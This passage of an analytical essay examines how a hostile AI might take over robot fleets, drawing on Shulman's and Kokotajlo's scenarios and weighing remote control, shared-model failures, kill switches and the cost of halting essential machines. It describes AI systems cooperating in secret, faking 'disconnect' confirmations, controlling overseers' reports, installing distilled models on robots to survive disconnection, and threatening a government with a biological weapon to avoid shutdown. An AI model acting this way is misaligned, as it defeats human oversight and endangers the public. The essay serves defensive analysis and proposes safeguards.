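The order of events in his argument fits the documented cases, in which researchers almost always got into a computer first and moved a machine later, if at all. His reply to Patel is convincing for robots that a hostile AI helped to design, but weaker for machines that people had already built, especially if their safety controllers cannot accept wireless updates.

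The argument also assumes that many AI systems would want to take over and would manage to cooperate in secret. Shulman himself thinks secret cooperation would be extremely difficult, because the systems would have to perform well every time people checked their work, even when the work was a plan for suppressing a robot revolt. He put the chance of a forcible takeover by any route at one in four or one in five.

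### Kokotajlo's robots run from data centres

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, describes a future in which nobody has to hack the robots. In September 2025 he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez how a company with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might expand into the physical world. The company would buy or partner with car factories and convert them to make robots. At first it would also hire millions of unskilled workers, and the AI would watch through their phones and tell them where each part goes.

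In Kokotajlo's scenario, robots would gradually replace the workers. He imagines machines like Tesla's humanoid Optimus "hooked up to a data centre", where superintelligences steer their arms to weld parts and drive screws. The robots would then build more factories, which would make more robots. He expects the speed of physical production to limit this growth more than the AI's ability to operate the machines does.

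Off-board control of this kind is technically plausible, since a server can already direct a robot's arms while the robot keeps its balance. The evidence that AI systems can control robots skilfully is weaker. Rodriguez pointed out that physical tasks people find easy have proved very hard for machines, and in 2026 Claude still could not nudge a beach ball back to its starting point. Kokotajlo replies that anything a person can do must be physically possible for a robot, and that superintelligences would speed up progress. It is much easier to judge whether robots could eventually match people's physical abilities than whether they could do so within a few years. Kokotajlo gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI progress would stall for a long time.

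In this scenario the company itself authorises the AI to command the robots, so the AI's orders would pass every signature and permission check even if its goals differed from the company's.

### Whether one failure could command every robot

One objection to central control is that a single failure could turn every robot against people. Kokotajlo's forecast supports this objection. He suggests that one to five companies might each run a million copies of their one to three leading models, so about ten "minds" would decide almost everything. Copies of a model share its faults, just as identical robots share software flaws.

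A fault in an AI model can affect every robot that uses the model, which may be more than one operator's fleet. Suppose ten companies each run 10,000 robots from their own servers, and six of them rent the same AI model from one provider. An intruder in one company's servers can reach 10,000 robots, but a fault in the rented model can affect 60,000, even though the six companies share no servers and may not know they have the same provider.

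The same false instruction would not necessarily work on every robot. The other 40,000 use different models, and even among the 60,000 that share one, the instruction may work on one task and fail on another, as it did in the simulated household. A second server that countersigns mass orders would also limit the damage, provided that it runs a different model.

### Whether people could halt the robots by cutting the link

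The opposing claim is that robots are safer if they depend on a data centre, because people can cut the connection. Whether this is true depends heavily on what the robots can do without it.

| What runs on the robot | What a hostile AI in the data centre could decide | What happens when people cut the link |
|---|---|---|
| Balance and a fallback | Every movement that the onboard limits allow | The robot finishes its last batch of movements and starts its fallback, usually within seconds |
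| An action model that needs instructions | Which task the robot does | The robot may finish the task, which can take minutes |
| An action model and a planner | The goal, and possibly the software that pursues it | The robot may continue until its battery or a time limit runs out |

Robots that leave the most to the data centre are therefore the easiest to misuse and also the easiest to halt.

Shulman doubts that a large AI could move onto the robots early on. The leading chips he describes have 80 or 160 gigabytes of fast memory. A model that takes up 80 terabytes would need

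80,000 GB ÷ 80 GB = 1,000 chips

of the smaller kind, far more than a robot can carry. But a model that only has to operate a piece of military equipment does not need most of what a general model knows. Developers can train a small model to copy part of what a large one does, a technique called distillation. Cutting the link would then separate the robots from the large AI without stopping the small ones it had already installed.

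People also have to control the link. An owner can unplug a home router, but the Hookii mower has its own mobile phone modem, which bypasses the owner's network. Mayoral-Vilches found that the G1 automatically restarted the programs that report to Unitree when somebody stopped them. He recommends blocking the traffic at the network instead, but says that complete isolation severely limits what the robot can do.

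An operator has similar trouble if its AI also manages the servers. Staff might press "disconnect" on a screen that the AI controls and get a false confirmation. A phone company can disable the robots' SIM cards, or an engineer can cut the power to the data centre, without relying on that screen. The AI should have no access to those controls, and the people who operate them need some way to tell that the AI has gone wrong. In Shulman's scenario they get no warning, because their reports come from computers that the AI has already taken over.

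### What it would cost to stop essential machines

Even with a working switch and a clear warning, people might hesitate to halt robots they depend on. Suppose a group of hospitals needs 1,000 deliveries of medicine and supplies a day. Robots make 900 of them, and staff could manage 400 in an emergency. Halting the robots would leave 600 deliveries undone every day, compared with 100 if staff could manage 900. The harm from halting the robots therefore depends on how many people still know how to do the work, and that number will probably fall as robots take over more of it.

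Halting the robots in a city that relied on them for food, waste collection and hospital supplies would be far more disruptive than the stoppage of Baidu's taxis in Wuhan. Whoever had the authority to halt them would face strong pressure to wait for better evidence, and a false alarm would also be expensive.

Shulman described a more extreme case, in which a government might not dare to destroy an AI's servers because the AI had shown that it could kill most of the country's population with a biological weapon. Patel replied that governments should prefer terrible losses to losing power completely. Shulman answered that leaders would be comparing certain death now with promises that might be true. His example assumes an AI far more capable than any that exists, but in ordinary cases, too, the ability to order a halt is useful only if the person in charge is willing to use it.

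Operators can prepare to make a halt less disruptive. They can divide a fleet so that staff can halt one district or one kind of task at a time, keep enough trained people to do the most urgent work by hand, and rehearse a halt. In the hypothetical fleet of 10,000 robots, operators could stop 1,000 in one city for an hour to measure how many blocked a road and how long 100 supervisors needed to clear them.
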